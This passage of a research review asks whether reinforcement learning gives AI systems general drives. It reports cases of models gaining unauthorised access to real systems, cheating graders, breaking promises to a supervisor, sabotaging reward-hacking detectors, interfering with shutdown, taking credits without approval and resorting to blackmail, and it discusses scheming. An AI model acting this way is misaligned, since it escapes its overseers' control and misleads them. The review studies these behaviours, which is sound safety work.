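Mini and colleagues could often steer the mouse to a chosen square by changing a single number. They set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value, as though cheese were at the matching place in the maze. With the real cheese removed, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each correct move on the way to the square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right.

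These channels may only record where the cheese is, rather than contain a desire for it, and a planner would need such a record too. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the mouse behave as though there were no cheese, and the vector worked in a different maze only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that the intervention mostly hid the cheese from the rest of the network. The best evidence for separate influences is that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

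Two shards also don't fully describe the mouse's goals. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and the team say in their post that they first dismissed such cases as exceptions. More importantly for the question of general drives, the mouse was trained on only one reward. It developed at least two attractions from that reward, and the experiment gives no sign that they merged into anything broader.

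### When an agent has several targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game called Heist. The agent has to reach a gem, and locked doors may block the way. In the hardest levels, it needs a blue key, then a green one, then a red one. The experimenters built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

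The agent strongly preferred one colour. A habit of following the usual order explains this better than a general drive for resources, which would give it no reason to favour one colour over another. The agent may also have lacked the information that the keys were useless, because it needed its keys to open doors in training.

This network used the same channels for all the targets, at different levels of activity. When the experimenters added 4.8 to every number in one layer, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. In the normal game, activity rises as the agent collects things, so adding to it may have made the network respond as though the agent already had the blue key.

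Sharing channels is a kind of compression, but the shared channels here seem to represent "what comes next", which is useful for any target and doesn't favour keys in general. The results come from one small network in one game, mostly from a single point in its training.

### Value systematization

A learner could come to treat several narrow values as special cases of a broader one, a process called value systematization. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) compares this with physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A person with several specific concerns about damage to nature might similarly come to care about the environment as a whole. Utilitarianism goes much further by replacing many moral rules with the single aim of increasing welfare.

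In Ngo's account, simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. An AI that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these into a desire for power over the world. That desire would be a fully general drive, but reinforcement would first have to make the AI value all three things for their own sake, which is possible according to shard theory.

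Ngo suggests several pressures towards simpler values:

- Training tends to find simple solutions, and common techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters, strengthen this tendency.
- Developers want models that generalise to new tasks, so they may add further pressure towards simplicity.
- If training rewards a model for explaining its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that it can explain briefly.
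- A model may reason about how to trade off its values in an unfamiliar situation, and further training may then build its conclusions into its weights.

Gradient descent also favours conservatism, because it changes a network in small steps. Ngo expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people, since artificial networks can be larger than brains and have less need to save space. Training can even make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI might want resources in general, but its later training might include only money. Wanting money would then earn just as much reward as wanting resources, and the broader value may disappear if the narrower one is simpler.

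A simple value can require complicated plans, which weakens the pressure towards simplicity. Someone who wants only to increase welfare has to work out how lying, promising and stealing affect it. Whether the whole mind becomes simpler depends on how much of that knowledge it already has, as in the description-length count, where the planner took up most of the space. Ngo acknowledges this difficulty and says the whole idea is very speculative.

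Conflict between values could be another reason to systematize. Ngo argues that an agent with separate rules often has no defined way to choose when two of them clash, and that a broader value gives it one. But a commenter on the essay points out that the agent can instead add a special case for that clash. Chess players develop their skill in a similar way, by adding more and more exceptions to their rules.

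Handling conflicts between rules as special cases could use a lot of memory, since 100 rules form 4,950 pairs and each pair might need its own exception. An agent can avoid most of this by giving every rule a weight and choosing the action with the highest total, which is roughly how bidding between shards works. This takes only 100 numbers and settles every conflict except ties, and the agent still has 100 separate values. The need to settle conflicts therefore doesn't by itself favour a single broad value.

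Another objection in the same discussion is that an agent has no reason to move from narrow values to broad ones. If it cares about Alice and Bob, it may find "help people in general" a convenient shortcut for large-scale planning, but it would still judge the results by what happens to Alice and Bob. The commenter thinks people come to value such shortcuts for their own sake mainly because their values drift. Ngo replies that the narrow values were never fully defined. Someone who values honesty may not know what counts as lying until they have a broader theory, and that theory may change what they mean by honesty.

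The human case is also weak evidence for strong systematization. Ngo notes that we rarely try to systematize our taste in food, and that morality may be the area where we do it most. Other commenters cite research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that, even in morality, educated Westerners are the most inclined to justify every judgement by a single principle such as harm. If so, the habit may come more from schooling than from learning from reward alone.

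Ngo considers shards broadly compatible with systematization, but thinks shard theorists underestimate how far one group of values could weaken the others. For example, a person who values honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it helps.

An experimenter could look for systematization by offering a learner a new way to gain control. Suppose a robot has come to like charging its battery, collecting tools and opening cupboards. The experimenter tells it that a password gives access to every machine in the building, then leaves it without a task. The robot would have little reason to want the password if its three likings were separate, but it should want the password if it had come to see all three activities as ways of gaining control, even though no password had ever led to a reward.

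### Is control the base of human values?

Jacob Cannell thinks a broad drive was present from the start. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that human values look complicated but come largely from a few simple principles, the most important of which is empowerment, or control over one's future. Because agents with very different final goals all benefit from such control, Cannell concludes that an AI can be safe without a detailed model of what people want, as long as it increases their empowerment instead of its own.

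Much of what people do increases their options, but they could do it for different reasons, as with the desire for money. They might have an inborn liking for options, have learned to value them, or calculate that options will help them get other things they want. Empowerment would be a base of human values only in the first case, because in the other two the behavior could come from entirely specific wants.

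People also give up options for things they value more, as couples do when they promise to stay together. Cannell could reply that some such choices increase options in the long run, or that they are exceptions allowed by the "almost" in the title. But an AI that cared only about keeping a person's options open would have a reason to discourage any commitment that permanently reduced them, even one the person wanted to make.

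### Can a calculation replace curiosity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the opposite view in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They agree that any capable agent has to investigate its surroundings, but deny that it has to enjoy doing so. It can calculate the value of information instead, which is the improvement it expects from being able to choose after an observation:

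$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb E_o\left[\max_a\mathbb E[U\mid a,o]\right]-\max_a\mathbb E[U\mid a]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is what the agent might observe, and $U$ measures how well the outcome serves the agent's goals. In the hallway with two rooms, this calculation gave reading the notice a value of up to 1/12.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculating agent could work out when exploring is worthwhile, even if it can't foresee what it will discover. They give the example of an odd patch of ground that turns out to hide treasure. A curious person might dig there for no particular reason, but the agent could dig because it had learned from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth a look. Suppose one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 1,000 minutes of work. A look is then worth 5 minutes on average, so the agent should investigate if looking takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 10.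 It could also adjust its estimates as it learned more, whereas people stay curious about puzzles that are of no use to them.

This is a strong argument that intelligence doesn't require curiosity, but it is weaker as a prediction about training, because a learner may need to explore long before it can make such estimates. In the experiments by Sorg and colleagues, the simulated bird did much better with a bonus for trying neglected actions until it could plan far enough ahead. An agent could acquire a taste for exploring while it was still a poor planner and keep it afterwards, particularly if exploring rarely reduced its reward.

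Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation of which discoveries would serve its other goals. This seems to conflict with another part of their argument. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to become capable of happiness, because its happy successor would make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity, because its successor would ignore every discovery that served no other goal. However, they distinguish having a drive from endorsing it, and an AI might gladly remove an impulse to explore that it regarded as a distraction. They also allow that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as people did.

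## What language models trained on many tasks come to pursue

Developers now train language models on many separately scored tasks, so these models are a natural place to look for general drives that grew out of narrow rewards. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as repairing a program, where the reward may depend on whether the program passes automated tests.

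Every such job has a goal and a grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work. Many jobs also require the model to find information, and some are easier with more money, computing time or access. Training could therefore strengthen a drive to finish tasks, to raise scores, to gather information, or to keep resources and options. The simpler learners had no close counterpart to a drive to raise scores. The mouse in the maze could not represent the program that scored it, but a language model was trained on text about how developers train language models and can often predict what a grader will check.

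In ordinary training, a model with any of these four drives would repair a program in much the same way, by reading the files, using the computing time it had, making the tests pass and collecting its reward. The useful evidence comes from situations where the drives would lead to different actions.

### Finishing the task

Some of the most serious cases of models pressing on with a task involve Anthropic's Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a real connection open. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active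 work.

Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic re-ran the model from points within the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

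Anthropic describes the models as reckless, meaning they tended to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to stop the exercise. A search of about 481 million other transcripts found no further incidents as severe.

These incidents are weaker evidence for a drive to finish than they may seem. The exercises were still running, so breaking in served the models' current goal, and a planner without such a drive would have done the same if it gave too little weight to harm. A drive to finish should persist after somebody cancels the task. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they blanked out the task description partway through, and their agents' behavior looked more like momentum than a drive.

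It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Anthropic looked during reinforcement learning for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had used to explain away the evidence. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on, and no single cause stood out. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. These findings concern the biased reasoning, though, and task rewards could still have encouraged the recklessness.

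Milder cases are more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting around limits on a tool, accessing restricted data, and submitting a form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the security incidents and found minimal real-world impact. They too look more like attempts to complete a task than signs of a general desire for access.

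### Raising the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, or in a way that defeats the task's purpose. It is common enough to make models' abilities harder to measure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

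How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 toList the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate suggests that training on many scored tasks does not always produce a strong tendency to cheat.

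A low rate doesn't rule out a drive to score well, because a model may have learned that graders penalise cheating. A high rate doesn't establish such a drive either. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. It might have done that only to finish the job, without considering its score.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether the model behaves differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that the company's leadership preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both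 copies moved towards the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

The conflict between the two authorities is essential. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it in order to please them. Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the copies as

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

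Here $R_1$ is how often the model takes an action when it believes that the grader prefers the action and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it takes the same action when the preferences are reversed. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then chose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the two rates.

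| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A similar pattern appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when those other three conflicted with one another, so it had not simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

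This is the best evidence from language models that reinforcement learning on many tasks can strengthen something those tasks share, but it is not yet evidence of a general drive in the strict sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Also, a model that believes a grader is present has no reason to think the score is useless. A stricter test would be to convince the model that nobody is scoring it, then see whether it still gives something up to satisfy the old scoring rule.

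### When reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may change in other ways too. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through invented documents or in its prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew could be cheated on in these ways.

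The model learned to cheat on its tasks, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious characters, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

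Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable each reduced the spread from cheating to broader misbehaviour. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, cut the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time.

The effect of inoculation prompting is hard to explain by reinforcement alone. The model took much the same actions for much the same rewards with and without permission to cheat, yet it behaved very differently afterwards. A likely explanation is that unauthorised cheating fits the character of an AI that defies its developers, while authorised cheating fits an obedient one. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour probably depended on associations the model had learned from text, as in the fine-tuning experiments where a general bad character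 was easier to learn than a narrow one. Although sabotaging a detector might help a model keep cheating, much of the other misbehaviour, such as cooperating with criminals, had nothing to do with raising a score.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. For one stylistic choice, they measured how much more often each model chose an option when it believed the grader preferred it. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the increase was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before and only 15 afterwards. Training a model to cheat can therefore make it much more responsive to its grader, but the size of the change depends heavily on the model or on how it learned to cheat.

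### Gathering information

The evidence for a drive to gather information is weaker. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 model searched for its grader or read the scoring script in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Both models looked for information that would help them score well, which they could do without a general drive to gather information.

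Exploration can transfer to new tasks, as it did with PAPRIKA, but every group of tasks in that experiment had something worth finding. The internal research model in one of Anthropic's security incidents spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real. The answer was relevant to whether it should continue, but the model reached the wrong conclusion. A fair test would use a version of the garage full of closed drawers where the model already has everything it needs.

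### Keeping resources and options

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They gave models a goal, such as making money, and checked whether the models pursued it by means nobody had requested, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. Survival belongs in the same category as resources because, as Tarsney points out, an agent that is still alive has at least some power to pursue its goals.

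Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning showed such behaviour about twice as often as models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. This fits the idea that training on outcomes strengthens instrumental goals. But the two groups differed in more than their training rewards. A model that reasons at length may find more ways to reach the goal in its prompt, and it could pursue money or survival as a means to that goal without wanting either for its own sake.

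In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) separated calculation from drive more carefully. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a team's cloud budget was running out, and the model could take credits from another team without approval. In another, the machine the model was working on was about to shut down, and the model could interfere with the shutdown controls. Each job had eight versions, and each model did every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

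| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The versions with a permitted shortcut are the most informative. The number fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut became useless for the job, whereas a model that wanted extra credits or a longer life for its own sake would be expected to take them anyway. The effect of blocking the official procedure also fits the view that models took the shortcut to get the job done, because it was then the only way to finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues read the records of 83 runs in which a model clearly took a shortcut for the sake of the job, and found that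 it had tried the official procedure first in 74 of them.

This test comes closer than any other on language models to the second half of the criterion for a general drive, and the models mostly did not show one. The test could still have missed a weak drive. The jobs were short, so a model that valued resources for long projects had little reason to collect them. The seven jobs also involved different things, from computing credits to hidden notes for later sessions, and too few runs ended in a shortcut for a reliable comparison of each job.

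Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When the official procedure could not cover a budget shortfall, GPT-5.5 reported the remaining gap and left the job unfinished. If it had a strong drive to finish tasks, it should have taken a shortcut instead.

### Text, prompts and habits

A language model can behave as if it wanted something because its training text includes characters who did. The rat in the hub example had no stories to imitate. Anthropic describes a language model as simulating a character, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves. A model trained on stories in which AIs fight for survival might reproduce that behaviour without any reward for surviving.

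In Anthropic's tests set in a fictional company, Claude resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now traces this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Behaviour learned from such text can't count as a drive that grew from narrow rewards, however general it looks. But text is unlikely to explain every change during reinforcement learning. The early and late stages of o3 shared the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from the training in between, although that training may have brought out a character that was already there. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* leaves open whether later training gives a model goals beyond those of the character, and whether longer training will make models less like characters.

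The prompt can also supply the goal. A model that is told to make money and then seeks computing power is pursuing the user's goal, perhaps badly. Conflicting or ambiguous instructions can also explain a model's behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up to experiments in which models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The follow-up attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions. Experimenters can reduce this problem by making the rules clear, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, or by removing the task. Even then, a model may try to work out what the experimenter wants. When Højmark and colleagues put a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user. This is one reason they used training documents instead.

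Finally, a habit can look like a goal. A coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" because this often raised its score, and it could do this in every program it saw without representing a grader. Changing its beliefs about the grader should not affect that habit, whereas a model that pursues a high score should stop once it learns that skipped tests count against it. The small effect in Kimi K2.5 might mean that its cheating was mostly habit, though the invented documents may also have influenced that model less.

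*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That would be a serious problem if the aim were to find a single true goal inside the network. It matters less when a habit, a copied character and a drive would produce different behaviour in a new situation, because an experimenter can then test for those differences without settling what a goal is.

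### Which motives training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to compare these explanations. They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are much like shards and gain influence when training strengthens the actions they lead to. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. They use the word only to predict behaviour and don't assume the network contains a separate part for each motive.

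Consider a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing a second model that rates its work. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping its influence after training.
- A schemer wants something that its influence could bring about later, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to get there.
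- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the rater in another, which together earn as much reward.

An agent could develop a drive for resources in two ways. It might like gathering resources within coding tasks because they help it earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this motive is not enough on its own, since the agent also has to use the resources to do the job, but it could survive as part of a kludge of motives. Alternatively, the agent might want long-term power and do well in training because a successful model gets to act in the world. It would then seek reward as a means to power, the reverse of the way a conditioned reinforcer forms.

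They argue that training on varied tasks can produce a general motive. Each time an agent meets a task for which it has no ready-made motive, but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens the more general motive that led it to the right action, not its narrow ones. But if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, an agent may need only one narrow motive for each.

Suppose an agent trains in 1,000 environments that use only five scoring methods, and it acquires a narrow motive for each method after one success. A general motive then has an advantage in only five environments, because the narrow motives work just as well in the other 995. If each environment used a different scoring method, the general motive would have an advantage in all of them. On this account, a general motive's advantage depends on how many different things earn reward rather than on the number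 of tasks.

Selection alone doesn't determine which motive a model learns, because several motives can earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add what they call priors, meaning everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. Pretraining is an important one. Many models also probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some ways of cheating that would earn reward, so training never strengthens those behaviours. A bias towards simplicity may favour a single general motive, although a bias towards speed may favour a kludge, because a rule for the present context takes less reasoning. There are also far more possible long-term goals that would lead to scheming than kinds of fitness-seeking. A commenter objects that such a count is worthless without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, much as Thorstad objects to counting reshuffled rewards.

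A model can also come to pursue as an end what it first pursued as a means. A schemer pursues reward in training to serve some other goal. If it does nothing else in training, it never uses the part of its network that would make it stop pursuing reward. That part might degrade from disuse, leaving a model that only pursues reward. This drive would form without reward having to gain value of its own.

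The existing evidence fits a mixture better than any pure type. The grader's growing influence on o3 is what we would expect if training selected for fitness-seeking, but the uneven results across tests suggest that the tendency depends on context. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained behaved well in conversation and badly as an agent, which also looks like a kludge. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that largely wants to help but whose "drive to score well" makes its work sloppy, and describes the current situation as somewhat similar.

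Such a motive may change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seeking motives are unstable and could change during use, for instance as copies of a model influence each other through shared context. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original account leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. Selection might explain why a model first came to care about its score without predicting what it would care about after reflecting.

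### Training runs that could separate the explanations

*From personas to intentions* calls for evidence that can distinguish between competing accounts of a model's motives. Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor way to get this evidence because the models differ in too many respects. Comparing o3 at different stages of training is better, but at a later stage the model has had more training of every kind, so the number of tasks, the variety of scoring and the model's ability may all have changed together.

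A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one pretrained model in the same 1,000 environments for the same number of attempts. Some copies would train with five scoring methods and others with hundreds. The experiment would also include copies of a second model, whose pretraining left out stories and arguments about AIs that seek power or game their tests. That model would still have to learn what a grader is, because otherwise it could not seek a grader's approval. To test for a drive for resources, the experimenters would vary how many of the environments made spare computing credits useful.

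All the copies would then face unfamiliar tasks, including some where a higher score or more credits could no longer help and the model had had every chance to learn this. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the tendency | Before reinforcement learning | With more scoring methods | Without the stories | When it no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from text | Already present | Little change | Weaker | May persist |
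| Calculation from the goal in the prompt | Present if the model can plan | Little change | Little change | Stops |
| Separate habits | Absent | Weaker on unfamiliar tasks | Little change | Persists where the task looks familiar |
| General drive formed by reward | Absent or weak | Stronger | Little change | Persists |

Real models could combine several of these, so the results might fall between the rows. Comparing how much each behavior changed would still help. If more varied scoring made a model follow the grader more closely but had no effect on its use of spare credits, training would have strengthened score-seeking without producing a drive for resources.

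A model that wants to look good could spoil the comparison by recognising the tests. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a partial remedy they call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence after training should refuse, to avoid being found out. But a model that wants to do what its developers intend might also refuse, so the developers could not tell from a refusal which of those two they had.
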